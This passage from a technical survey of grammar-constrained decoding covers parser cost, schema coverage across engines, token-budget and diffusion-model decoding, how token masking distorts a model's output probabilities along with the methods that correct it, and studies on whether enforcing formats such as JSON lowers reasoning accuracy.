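The second grammar adds a nonterminal, T, that does exactly what S does. Their method of translating a grammar into an automaton with a stack creates one starting state, an entry state and an exit state for each nonterminal, and one state for each position in each alternative. The alternative `a<S>b` has four positions, counting both ends, and the empty alternative has one. The first grammar therefore needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 8 states, and the second needs 1 + 4 + 8 + 2 = 15. An engine that scans all its states at every step does almost twice as much work with the second grammar.

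Ambiguity can cost far more than that, as in the grammar that builds strings of `a`s and `b`s by joining shorter ones:

```
<S> ::= <S><S> | a | b
```

Under this rule, a string of four letters has five derivation structures, and a string of 20 letters has about 1.8 billion. A parser can store shared parts once instead of listing every structure separately, but it still has to record every way of splitting every stretch of text. The tenth letter adds 45 splits and the hundredth adds 4,950, so the work per token grows with the square of the text's length, and the total work grows with the cube.

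All this work is useless for masking. Alpay and Senturk proved it unavoidable only for engines that record every structure, which a mask doesn't require. Still, a grammar's author can detect the problem only from the running time, not from the outputs. Deterministic grammars rule it out because they give each string only one structure.

### Schemas that engines don't fully support

Developers who want JSON usually supply a schema, which the engine translates into its own rules. The guarantee covers only those rules, so if the engine ignores a requirement in the schema, its output can still break the schema.

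Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from sources such as public code repositories, function-calling datasets and the configuration files of Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. They tested Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar, the grammar module of llama.cpp (a program for running models locally), and the services of OpenAI and Google. They distinguish three kinds of coverage:

- **Declared coverage:** the engine accepts the schema without reporting an error.
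- **Empirical coverage:** the output that the engine produced in the experiment fits the schema.
- **True coverage:** the engine allows exactly the documents that fit the schema.

True coverage means the engine is sound and complete for that schema. Testing documents cannot establish this, since a schema may allow infinitely many. Geng and colleagues generated one document per schema, so their results provide little evidence of completeness. An engine that wrongly forbade most valid documents would still have passed if the one it produced was valid.

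The best engine supported twice as many schemas as the worst. Guidance had the highest empirical coverage on six of the eight sets of schemas, and llama.cpp on the other two. The commercial services came last on all sets but one, but when they accepted a schema, their output nearly always fitted it. This suggests that the companies chose to support only the features they could enforce reliably, which helps developers because a rejected schema is easier to handle than output that breaks the schema without warning.

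Outlines often exceeded the experiment's 40-second time limit. It took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process some common features, such as a minimum or maximum number of items in a list. Counting is slow because a finite automaton needs a separate state for each possible number of items.

These results date from January 2025, and engines have changed since. The August 2026 paper on parser stack classification tested several engines on finished documents, both valid and invalid, for 1,000 schemas. This kind of test can reveal whether an engine forbids too much or allows too much. XGrammar, llguidance and GreatGramma each classified at least 99.6% of the documents correctly. But the paper used only schemas that its own translation program had handled correctly, which excludes many of the difficult features.

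### Errors in engines and grammars

A proof that masking works applies to the algorithm, but the program that implements it may still have bugs. In Park and colleagues' tests, XGrammar couldn't compile the Java grammar, and it crashed or looped forever on the Python and Go grammars. SynCode blocked a valid token in Go. In the 2026 comparison, llguidance rejected the Go grammar as too complex, and Formatron accepted only 67% of a set of valid SQL files, apparently because it didn't allow column aliases in queries.

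A crash is visible, but if an engine wrongly forbids a token, every finished output is still valid, and the user may never learn that the model would otherwise have produced something else. A mistake in the grammar has the same effect. The SQL grammar supplied with SynCode had no rule for the operator NOT in conditions, so a decoder using it would have had to find another way to write a query for customers who are not in France.

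Even with a correct grammar, the lexer can cause valid code to be rejected. Lexers normally form the longest word they can, so in Java they read the `>>` at the end of `List<List<T>>` as one operator instead of two closing brackets. GreatGramma would therefore reject this code. The grammar in Park and colleagues' tests leaves out generics, so the problem didn't affect their results.

### Finishing within a budget

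A correct mask ensures that a text can always be completed, but not that the decoder completes it before reaching its token limit. With the list grammar, a model could keep adding `,A` and never close the parenthesis. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how far a text is from completion.

The distance is the smallest number of tokens that would complete the text. After considering a candidate token, the decoder compares the distance with the number of tokens it would have left, and discards the candidate if the distance is greater. Suppose the budget for an ntuple is five tokens and every token is a single character:

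| Text so far | Tokens left | Candidate | Needed afterwards | Left afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 4 | `(` | 3 | 3 | keep |
| `((` | 3 | `(` | 4 | 2 | discard |
| `(A` | 3 | `,` | 2 | 2 | keep |
| `(A,` | 2 | `(` | 3 | 1 | discard |
| `(A,B` | 1 | `,` | 2 | 0 | discard |
| `(A,B` | 1 | `)` | 0 | 0 | keep |

An ordinary mask would allow all six candidates.

Since there are infinitely many stacks, the program precomputes distances only for stacks up to a certain height and computes the rest as needed. Some distances may be too large, but none are too small, so every candidate it keeps has a completion that fits within the budget. Collura and colleagues prove that the decoder always returns a valid output if the program finds a completion within the budget at the start. Otherwise, the decoder reports that none was found instead of returning an invalid output.

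The method uses beam search. For each candidate text, it considers the model's most probable tokens and adds some that the automaton supplies, so that a token leading towards completion is always available. It also raises the scores of some tokens that bring the text closer to completion.

The first experiment asked Llama 3.1, in a version with 8 billion parameters, for 100 JSON documents with given schemas. The budget was 120 tokens, and Collura and colleagues repeated the test for some of the other decoders with up to 4,096:

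| Decoder | Valid JSON, 120 tokens | Fits schema, 120 tokens | Valid JSON, 4,096 tokens | Fits schema, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 64% | 57% | not tested | not tested |
| SynCode | 88% | 79% | 100% | 83% |
| Outlines | 94% | 90% | 99% | 91% |
| Guidance | 96% | 89% | 98% | 90% |
| Distance-guided | 100% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

A larger budget allowed the other decoders to complete more documents, but the gains stopped at 512 tokens. Beyond that, SynCode's average time per document rose from 13 seconds to 114 without any improvement. Collura and colleagues conclude that the decoders keep opening new objects and lists because they have no signal to stop. That would explain the documents that never ended, but not the 17% of SynCode's documents that were complete, valid JSON and still broke the schema. There, SynCode must have enforced something looser than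 the schema, and a measure of distance alone wouldn't have helped.

In the other experiments, the models translated questions into SQL queries and instructions for drones into logical formulas. All distance-guided outputs were valid. With the same Llama model, 61% of the SQL queries returned the right result with distance guidance, compared with 54% without a constraint. A query took 9.9 seconds on average instead of 0.9. The preparation for SQL took 3 hours and 40 minutes, but it is needed only once per grammar and vocabulary.

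Beam search wasn't needed to keep the output valid, but it improved the answers. When a smaller Llama model kept only one candidate text at a time, all its SQL queries were valid, but only 26% returned the right result, compared with 46% without any constraint. If the rules exclude every token the model proposes for its only candidate, the decoder has to use one proposed by the automaton, which takes no account of the question. With four candidates, the constrained model reached 51%.

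A token budget can also force a decoder to leave out content. If A, B and C all passed the test, a decoder limited to five one-character tokens can't write `(A,B,C)`, which needs seven. It would have to return a shorter valid list that omits at least one of them.

### Filling gaps in any order

All these decoders add to the end of a text. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of empty positions and fill them in any order, so a model may write the end of a program before its beginning. A half-finished output then has gaps, and a parser that reads from left to right cannot get past the first one.

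*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) replaces the completable prefix with a more general condition, that some way of filling the gaps must produce a string in the language. Where □ marks a gap, `(A□)□C)` meets this condition, because putting `,(B` in the first gap and a comma in the second gives `(A,(B),C)`. The string `(A□)(□)` doesn't meet it, because an opening parenthesis can't directly follow a closing one in the list grammar.

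The method checks the condition in three steps:

1. Build a finite automaton that accepts every possible filling. For `(A□)□C)`, it reads `(A`, then anything, then `)`, then anything, then `C)`.
2. Combine the automaton with the grammar to get a new grammar for the strings that satisfy both. Each nonterminal now comes in many versions, one for every pair of automaton states. For example, one version of "list" covers only lists that take the automaton from state 2 to state 5.
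3. Find out whether the new grammar describes any string at all. Mark the nonterminals that can produce a string of terminals directly, then those that can produce one from parts already marked, and so on. If this process marks the goal, the gaps can be filled.

The new grammar can be very large. An automaton with 100 states gives 10,000 versions of every nonterminal and up to a million versions of a rule with two nonterminals on its right-hand side. The program therefore creates only the rules that the search reaches. According to Mündler and colleagues' ICLR 2026 slides, their optimisations reduce the grammar's size by more than 99%.

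The decoder checks the model's proposed tokens one at a time instead of computing a mask for the whole vocabulary. If adding a token produces a string that fails the check, the decoder gets another proposal for the same position. After 100 failures it inserts a valid completion, which the search in the third step supplies with no extra computation. This is rarely necessary, because only 0.7% of valid completions were missing from the model's first 50 proposals.

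The experiments covered C++ programs, JSON documents and descriptions of molecules. All outputs followed the grammar except the few that ran out of time. The share that was also functionally correct, such as programs that passed their tests, rose by up to 7%. With models of about 7 billion parameters, generation took less than twice as long on average.

The check treats every gap as if it could hold text of any length, but a diffusion model has a fixed number of positions between two tokens. If one position remains in `(A□)` and every token is a single character, nothing can fill it. The check still accepts the string because a longer gap could hold `,B`. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from C in which the model closes the parentheses of a `for` statement with only one position between them, but the statement needs at least two semicolons there.

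Their own decoder takes the number of positions into account. A diffusion model predicts probabilities for all empty positions at once, and the decoder uses these to fill the gaps up to the last written token several times. It accepts the proposed token if an ordinary parser finds that at least one of the resulting prefixes can be completed.

This check never accepts a prefix whose gaps can't be filled, but it can reject one whose gaps can be filled if none of the samples works. In a test on C++ programs with about a fifth of the tokens removed, ten samples were enough to find a completable prefix in 98.1% of cases for one model and 97.3% for another. With this decoder, almost all outputs were valid in nearly every experiment. But like an ordinary mask, the check doesn't account for the maximum output length, so a prefix that passes may still need more positions than the model has left.

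## 2023–2026: what masking does to the model's probabilities

Even an exact mask changes which valid outputs a model tends to produce. At each step, the allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities, but the relative probabilities of complete valid outputs can shift drastically. The usual baseline is the conditional distribution, which gives the probabilities complete outputs would have if the model ran without a mask, invalid outputs were discarded and the remaining probabilities were rescaled to add up to one.

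Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, show the difference with a grammar that allows only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings of 0s and 1s that begin with 1. Suppose the model always writes five digits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so that all 32 strings are equally likely. Discarding the 15 invalid strings leaves 17, so 00000 should have a chance of 1/17, or about 6%.

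With a mask, the chance is 1/2. The mask allows both digits at the first step. After a 1 it blocks nothing, but after a 0 it allows only more 0s, and rescaling gives each of them a probability of 1.

| String | Model without a mask | Conditional distribution | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each string that begins with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the others | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

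The rescaling causes the distortion. If r_i is the share of the model's probability that falls on allowed tokens at step i, then

```
masked probability = model's probability / (r_1 × r_2 × ... × r_n)
```

For 00000, the first share is 1 and the other four are 1/2, so its probability rises sixteenfold. For the strings that begin with 1, every share is 1, so their probabilities stay the same. Masking therefore gives the largest increase to the outputs along which it removed the most probability.

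The grammar comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on Mistral's Mixtral model. They asked the model for a binary string that ends with a 1. About 90% of its strings did without the mask, but only 30% did with it, because the decoder often began with a 0 and the grammar then allowed only 00000.

### The factor that masking leaves out

Suppose the text so far is u and the mask allows token t. The survival probability of t, as Alpay and Senturk call it, is the chance that the model, left to itself after u and t, would go on to finish a valid output. The correct weight for t is

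```
weight(t) = p(t) × s(t)
```

where p(t) is the model's probability for the token and s(t) its survival probability. The decoder then rescales the weights to add up to one. The rule is correct because p(t) × s(t) is the total probability, given u, of all valid outputs that continue with t.

In the five-digit example, a first digit of 0 has a survival probability of 1/16, since four more 0s must follow, and a first digit of 1 has a survival probability of 1. The weights are 1/32 and 16/32, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17. Masking replaces every survival probability above 0 with 1, so it treats a token that almost always leads to invalid text the same as one that never does.

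Greedy decoding has the same problem. Suppose the model gives an opening 0 a probability of 0.51 and each later 0 only 0.1, while after an opening 1 both digits are equally likely at every later step. A greedy decoder with a mask would write 00000 every time, although the model gives each of the other valid strings about 600 times the probability.

### When the distortion is large

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking is exact at a given step if and only if all allowed tokens have the same survival probability, which is a token's chance of leading to a valid output. Even a one-in-a-million chance does no harm if every allowed token shares it, because the common factor cancels out in the rescaling.

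Alpay and Senturk bound the distortion at one step using the spread, which is the highest survival probability among the allowed tokens divided by the lowest. They measure distortion by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance is at most the square root of half the natural logarithm of the spread. If the spread is 1.02, masking can't shift any probability at that step by more than about 0.1.

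The bound is less useful for showing that a distortion is large. In the five-digit example, the spread is 16 and the formula gives 1.18, which sets no limit because the distance can't exceed 1. The actual distance at the first step is 0.44. A large spread can also be harmless. If the model gave the opening 0 a probability of only 0.001, masking would still exaggerate it, but 00000 would remain rare. A serious distortion requires a token that the model is likely to choose but unlikely to follow with a valid completion.

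Limits on words can create such traps, just as brackets can. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) had a model continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. With masking, one continuation read "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The mask allowed the token "mortg" because it has five letters, but then blocked the letters needed to finish "mortgage".

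Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the total variation distance between masking and the conditional distribution for languages small enough to list in full. For JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid documents, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 with Qwen3-8B. For balanced brackets it reached 0.996, meaning almost no overlap, because the model had only about a one-in-ten-million chance of writing a valid bracket string unaided. In another test, with a simple stand-in for a language model, the distance was 0.42, and masked outputs averaged 5.9 characters when they should have averaged 2.8.

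Nie and colleagues also examined speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together under a rule that provably preserves the large model's distribution. If both models are masked, the rule preserves the large model's masked distribution, including its distortion. Samples from 33 combinations of models and grammars matched this prediction to within 0.007.

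*Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) measures a similar bias in diffusion models by comparing their constrained outputs with unconstrained outputs that happened to satisfy the rule.

### Why nobody simply computes the factor

Rejection sampling, which generates without a mask and discards invalid outputs, samples exactly from the conditional distribution, but it can take many attempts, which masking was meant to avoid. It would need about two attempts per valid string in the five-digit example, but about ten million with Qwen3-8B in the bracket example.

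Calculating survival probabilities directly is practical only in special cases, such as a format with a few thousand possible documents. Nie and colleagues prove that for context-free grammars in general, the calculation is at least as hard as counting the strings of a given length in the language, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. The language model's probability for each token also depends on the entire preceding text, so a program can't calculate the probabilities for one part of the grammar and reuse them elsewhere.

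Most production systems omit the factor. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that, to their knowledge, Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's service all use plain masking. Researchers have tried to estimate the factor, or to correct for its absence by generating more than one text.

### Learning from earlier outputs

Park and colleagues gave the name "grammar-aligned decoding" to the task of sampling valid outputs from the conditional distribution. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as an ordinary masked decoder, with every survival probability set to one. After each output, it works backward through the text and reduces the survival probabilities by the probability of the tokens that the mask removed.

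In the five-digit example, one visit to 00000 is enough to correct the estimates. The estimate for the prefix 0000 falls to 1/2, because half of its continuations are invalid. The estimate for 000 falls to 1/4, and so on down to 1/16 for the opening 0. From then on, the decoder produces 00000 with probability 1/17. In larger languages, the estimates start too high and fall towards the true values as the decoder explores more outputs. They are never too low, so the decoder doesn't rule out any valid output.

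ASAp can need many samples to improve the distribution. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs per problem, and on some problems the distribution had barely improved by the end. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to encounter each kind of error before it can account for it, and that the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

The effect on correct answers was mixed. On one problem, which asked for a short program to combine names, ASAp produced a correct solution in 1,588 of 2,000 outputs, while plain masking did so in 12. On another, which asked for a program to extract initials, ASAp produced 69 correct solutions and masking produced 363. ASAp converged slowly on that problem, and masking happened to favour the most probable answer.

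### Correcting with several texts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo, the method Lew and colleagues used, develops several texts side by side. It extends each by one token and multiplies its weight by the share of probability the model gave to allowed tokens. It then draws a new set from these texts in proportion to their weights, so texts with high weights are copied and those with low weights tend to disappear. Masking divides by these same shares, r_i, so multiplying by them undoes the distortion.

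In the five-digit example, half the texts begin with 0. At each later step their weight halves, because the mask has removed half the probability, while the other texts keep theirs. The expected share of texts that begin with 0 therefore falls like this:

```
Digits written    1     2     3     4     5
Share            1/2   1/3   1/5   1/9   1/17
```

These shares become exact only as the number of texts grows without limit. Each text needs its own run of the model, so the method takes about as much computation as beam search, although texts with the same beginning can share some of it. But beam search looks for the single most probable output, and with many candidates it completed "The Fed says" with just "no". Under the five-letter rule, sequential Monte Carlo produced a fluent passage that began "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

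*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) combined sequential Monte Carlo with ordinary token masks, and Dang and colleagues used this combination as a baseline on 500 database questions from Spider. With a single text, which amounts to plain masking, the result was right 59.8% of the time. With four texts it was right 65.4% of the time, and with eight, 67.2%.

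In 2025, Lipkin and colleagues developed adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which obtains the weights with less computation. Their program draws a token from the model's unmasked probabilities and checks only that token, instead of computing a mask for the whole vocabulary. If the token is invalid, the program excludes it and draws again. It also uses the pattern of rejections to estimate the total probability of the allowed tokens, and this estimate becomes the weight. The correction still requires several texts.

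*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises one finished output instead of developing many at once. In its simplest form, a masked decoder proposes a new output, which replaces the current one if it is accepted. In the five-digit example, a move from 00000 to a string that begins with 1 is always accepted, but the reverse move is accepted with probability 1/16. After many rounds, 00000 is the current string 1/17 of the time. Every proposal is valid, so the process can stop at any point, but stopping early leaves some of the bias. In a small test by Özgü and colleagues, the Monte Carlo method took between 2.4 and 20 times as long per valid output as their own method, which uses a correction learned in advance.

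### Asking a simpler model

Survival probabilities are hard to compute for a language model but can be easy to compute for a much simpler model. A hidden Markov model moves among a fixed number of hidden states, and its probability for the next token depends only on the current state. Dang and colleagues trained such a model to imitate Llama 3.1, using two million texts Llama generated. They then combined it with a finite automaton for the required format and calculated the chance that the simple model would finish validly within the token limit. The decoder uses this chance to adjust Llama's probabilities, and sequential Monte Carlo corrects the remaining error.

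Preparation took between two and five hours on a graphics processor, and generation was 3 to 10 times slower than without a constraint, depending on the number of hidden states. On Spider, Dang and colleagues also tested a version that enforces the token limit but has no learned part. The figures are percentages of queries that returned the right result:

| Decoder | One text | Four texts | Eight texts |
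|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Mask that enforces the token limit | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| The same with a hidden Markov model | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

The simple model's errors went uncorrected when there was only one text, which made the results worse. With eight texts, the model added almost nothing to what the token limit had already achieved. Its main benefit is reducing the number of texts needed. On a function-calling task, for example, four texts with the largest hidden Markov model gave 70.5% correct answers, while sixteen texts with an ordinary mask gave 69.7%.

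A finite automaton can't describe unlimited nesting. *Tractable Constrained Generation with LL(1) Grammars* (Maene and Van den Broeck) extends the idea to grammars in which the next symbol always determines which alternative applies. The original list grammar doesn't qualify because both alternatives for a list begin with a member, but the factored version, which reads the member first, qualifies. Even with a hidden Markov model, the exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the text's length. The paper's program, CTRL-CFG, therefore looks only a few tokens ahead and calculates the chance that the text can still be completed after them; with no look-ahead, it does ordinary masking.

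Maene and Van den Broeck tested CTRL-CFG on molecules written as strings and counted how many were chemically valid, which is a stricter condition than following the grammar. At the same level of variety, CTRL-CFG produced more valid molecules than plain masking and came close to rejection sampling. It also did better than Lipkin and colleagues' method with three or five texts. With a look-ahead of four tokens, a small Gemma 4 model matched the validity of a model about twice its size and ran 8.3% faster.

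### Reading the parser's state

SHIM, Özgü and colleagues' own method, learns only the correction and doesn't imitate the language model. For each grammar, they let the language model write 1,000 outputs without a mask and ran a parser over them. At every token they recorded the parser's state, the lexer's state and the token itself, along with whether the finished output was valid. They then trained a small statistical model to predict validity from these three items.

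The parser and lexer hold different information. The grammars in the main test describe formulas with operators such as `bvand`, `bvor` and `bvlshr`. After `(bv`, the parser has processed only the parenthesis because the operator name is incomplete, but the lexer's state shows which operators are still possible.

During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the predicted chance of a valid finish. Özgü and colleagues calculate that the ideal factors in the five-digit example are 2/17 for an opening 0 and 32/17 for an opening 1. If both digits start with a probability of 1/2, these factors change the probabilities to 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1.

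The test covered 14 of these grammars with the model Mistral-7B. The table shows the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the gap between two distributions, which is zero if they are identical:

| Method | Divergence from the conditional distribution | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (SynCode) | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 outputs | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, using only the next token | 0.129 | 2.45 |
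| SHIM, using all three items | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM was slightly faster than masking, probably because it avoided some long outputs that masking was forced to produce. Training took at most five minutes, not counting the time spent generating the 1,000 outputs. ASAp scored poorly partly because it was limited to 100 outputs, a twentieth of what Park and colleagues had allowed.

The measure also leaves out any valid string that the model itself did not produce in 1,000 attempts. In the Mixtral experiment, the model would almost never have written exactly 00000 without masking, so the measure would probably miss both this string and the excess probability that masking gives it. The scores therefore show how well a decoder preserves the model's preferences among its usual outputs, but not how often the decoder produces strings that the model would have avoided.

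There is little evidence on SQL. On three of the four Spider questions tested, SHIM came closer to the conditional distribution than masking did. It did worse on the fourth, the only one that required combining tables. But SHIM took about five seconds per query, while ASAp needed 84 minutes to produce a single output with the full SQL grammar.

Estimates have to be most accurate where the model rarely produces valid text. Nie and colleagues prove that if the average survival probability at a step is 0.1 and no estimate is off by more than 0.01, the total variation distance at that step is at most 0.11. If the estimates can be off by 0.05, the proof guarantees nothing. They also tried an estimate that takes little compute, based on the tokens allowed one step later. It reduced the distance by 14% for brackets but increased it for three JSON formats, where a single token could change everything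 that might follow.

### A learned part in the output layer

SHIM and the hidden Markov models add a trained component to a layer that had consisted only of written rules. Even when its predictions are bad, this component can't make an output invalid, because it only changes the relative probabilities of choices the rules already allow, as the weights did in Griswold's sentence generator.

With SHIM, rewriting a grammar rule can change how often an output appears, even if the language stays the same. This is because SHIM's predictions depend on parser states, which can differ between equivalent grammars. With a pure mask or an exact correction, equivalent grammars would give the same probabilities. SHIM also has to be retrained for each new model or grammar, whereas a mask needs no examples of a model's output.

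### What a correction restores

A perfect correction restores the proportions that valid outputs had in the model's own distribution. Suppose the model is asked who passed a test and assigns `(A,B)` three times the probability of `(A,C)`. A corrected decoder will return `(A,B)` three times as often, even if A and C passed. In that case, masking without the correction can happen to return the right answer more often.

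The conditional distribution can also misrepresent what the model would have answered in its own words. Suppose that without a mask the model writes "A and C passed" 90% of the time, `(A,C)` 4% of the time and `(B)` 6% of the time, so 94% of its answers name A and C. The list grammar doesn't allow that sentence, so the conditional distribution excludes it and gives `(B)` a probability of 60%. Even a decoder that reproduced this distribution perfectly would usually give an answer that the model gives only 6% of the time without a mask.

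## 2024–2026: whether a required format makes answers worse

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that language models reason less well when they have to answer in a format such as JSON. They tested five small or inexpensive models of the time on three reasoning tasks: solving arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of several names into one string (Last Letter), and working out where things end up after a series of swaps (Shuffled Objects).

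The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the tasks under three conditions: free-text answers, a prompt asking for JSON with given fields, and the provider's JSON mode. Tam and colleagues assumed that JSON mode worked by constrained decoding.

| Model | Task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
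| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |

At least for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the near-zero scores on Last Letter came from the order of the fields. In JSON mode, the model put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so it gave its answer before writing out any reasoning. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer service, which enforces a full schema, and the large losses disappeared. The model scored 91.7% on GSM8K, against 94.6% in free text, and 86.1% on Last Letter, against 83.1%.

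Other losses came from broken JSON. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt specified JSON fields, but 60% of those JSON answers couldn't be parsed. A working mask would have prevented these parsing errors.

On classification tasks, a required format often helped. On DDXPlus, where a model chooses a diagnosis from 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by narrowing the possible answers.

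### The reply from the makers of Outlines

In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the Outlines library, published a reply by Kurt. *Say What You Mean* argued that the study had compared different prompts rather than different decoders. One prompt for JSON mode told Llama 3 8B only "You must use the tool", without mentioning JSON or the fields, or identifying any tool.

Kurt also objected to the scoring. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to find the final answer in each response. On one set of recorded free-text answers to Last Letter, a simple search for the requested closing sentence found the right answer 35% of the time, while Claude found it 57%. Many answers were right but in the wrong form, such as "e-S-S-E" for ESSE. Adding a few search patterns raised the score to 61%, so Claude had also missed some correct answers.

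Kurt then ran Llama 3 8B again with a new prompt that showed the JSON fields and a worked example:

| Task | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

These results are good evidence that the large drops weren't inevitable, but poor evidence that constraints improve reasoning. Last Letter had 150 questions, so a difference of four points is only six questions. The schema also required exactly four capital letters, which gave the model some information about the answer. And .txt had a commercial interest in the result.

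Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. But the dispute left open how much of a loss in answer quality comes from asking for a format and how much comes from enforcing it, which later experiments could test.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran the same prompt with and without a mask to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of the mask. They tested six open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while the mask accounted for 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without the mask.

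The mask had a larger effect in one common case, mathematics in JSON, than it did overall. There the six models lost 6.6 points on average without the mask and 11.0 with it. So the mask isn't always a minor factor, although the request for JSON still caused more of the loss.

Newer closed models mostly avoided the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the small models of their families, all did slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format. When the mask was applied, Haiku and Grok kept their gains in JSON, the only format their providers could enforce. GPT-5.4 nano also handled JSON, but it lost 59 points on mathematics in XML. Lee and colleagues treat this as a fault specific to that model.

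*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, found that the largest drop in accuracy came from enforcing JSON rather than asking for it. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points on three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy result) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Such figures are easy to get wrong, however. An early score of 27% for Qwen resulted from thinking that had been cut short.

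### When a mask can't do harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) give a simple proof in *Constrained Decoding* that under some conditions a mask never lowers accuracy. The formula for masked probabilities divides the model's own probability for a valid output by the share of probability on allowed tokens at each step. None of these shares is greater than 1, so every valid output, including the correct answer if it is valid, is at least as likely with the mask as without it. Greedy decoding doesn't lose accuracy either, because the mask doesn't change an answer that was already correct and valid.

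The proof has three conditions. The prompt and the reasoning before the answer must be the same in both cases, the grammar must allow the correct answer, and a correct answer in the wrong format must count as wrong. The last condition matters a great deal. In the earlier example, the model answers "A and C passed" 90% of the time, `(A,C)` 4% and `(B)` 6%. If the mask removes the sentence at the first token and removes nothing after that, it raises `(A,C)` from 4% to 40%.

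| Who reads the answer | Correct without mask | Correct with mask |
|---|---|---|
| A program that accepts only the list format | 4% | 40% |
| A person who accepts any wording | 94% | 40% |

With the same model and the same question, the mask raises the score tenfold when a program reads the answers and cuts it by more than half when a person does. Tam and colleagues scored free text much as a person would, while Nguyen and colleagues score it as a program would, which suits software that has no second model to interpret its input. But the theorem from Nguyen and colleagues doesn't contradict the finding that a model may give its best answers in its own words.

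In one of their experiments, a model first reasoned freely about Last Letter questions, and a second model then extracted the answer from the same reasoning with and without a constraint. For six Qwen models, the constraint raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. The constraint was also built with knowledge of what a valid answer looks like, so not all of the gain came from the format.

Restricting the possible answers can matter far more for a weak model. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that trivial changes to the spacing of multiple-choice prompts cut Gemma 3 1B's score on one benchmark from 43% to zero, well below chance. When the prompt named the permitted answers and the decoder favoured those tokens, the score recovered to over 40%. The model could evidently still identify the right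 answers but had stopped giving them in the expected form.

### A grammar with no room for working

The proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same, but a grammar can prevent the model from reasoning at all before it answers. If the only valid outputs are "yes" and "no", the model has to decide with its first token. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) use complexity theory to show how this limits the problems a model can solve.

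A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Earlier work had shown that TC⁰ circuits, which have a fixed depth, can do everything the model does in one such step. A grammar that allows only finitely many answers limits the number of steps, so the whole calculation stays within TC⁰. Suppose the question is whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one junction to another. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ circuits can't answer this for networks of every size. If they are right, no model of this kind can do so under such a grammar.

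Without the grammar, the model can write down intermediate results and read them back. Each new token gives it another pass through the layers, and the text serves as memory. Banerjee and colleagues show that a suitably constructed model can carry out any step-by-step computation this way, given enough tokens. The remedy is therefore to add room for the steps to the grammar:

```
<answer> ::= yes | no
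<output> ::= <reasoning><answer>
```

The argument doesn't establish how large a network has to be before an actual model fails. It covers only grammars with a finite language, so it doesn't apply to the list grammar. The same limit applies without a mask to a model that has learned to reply with a single word.

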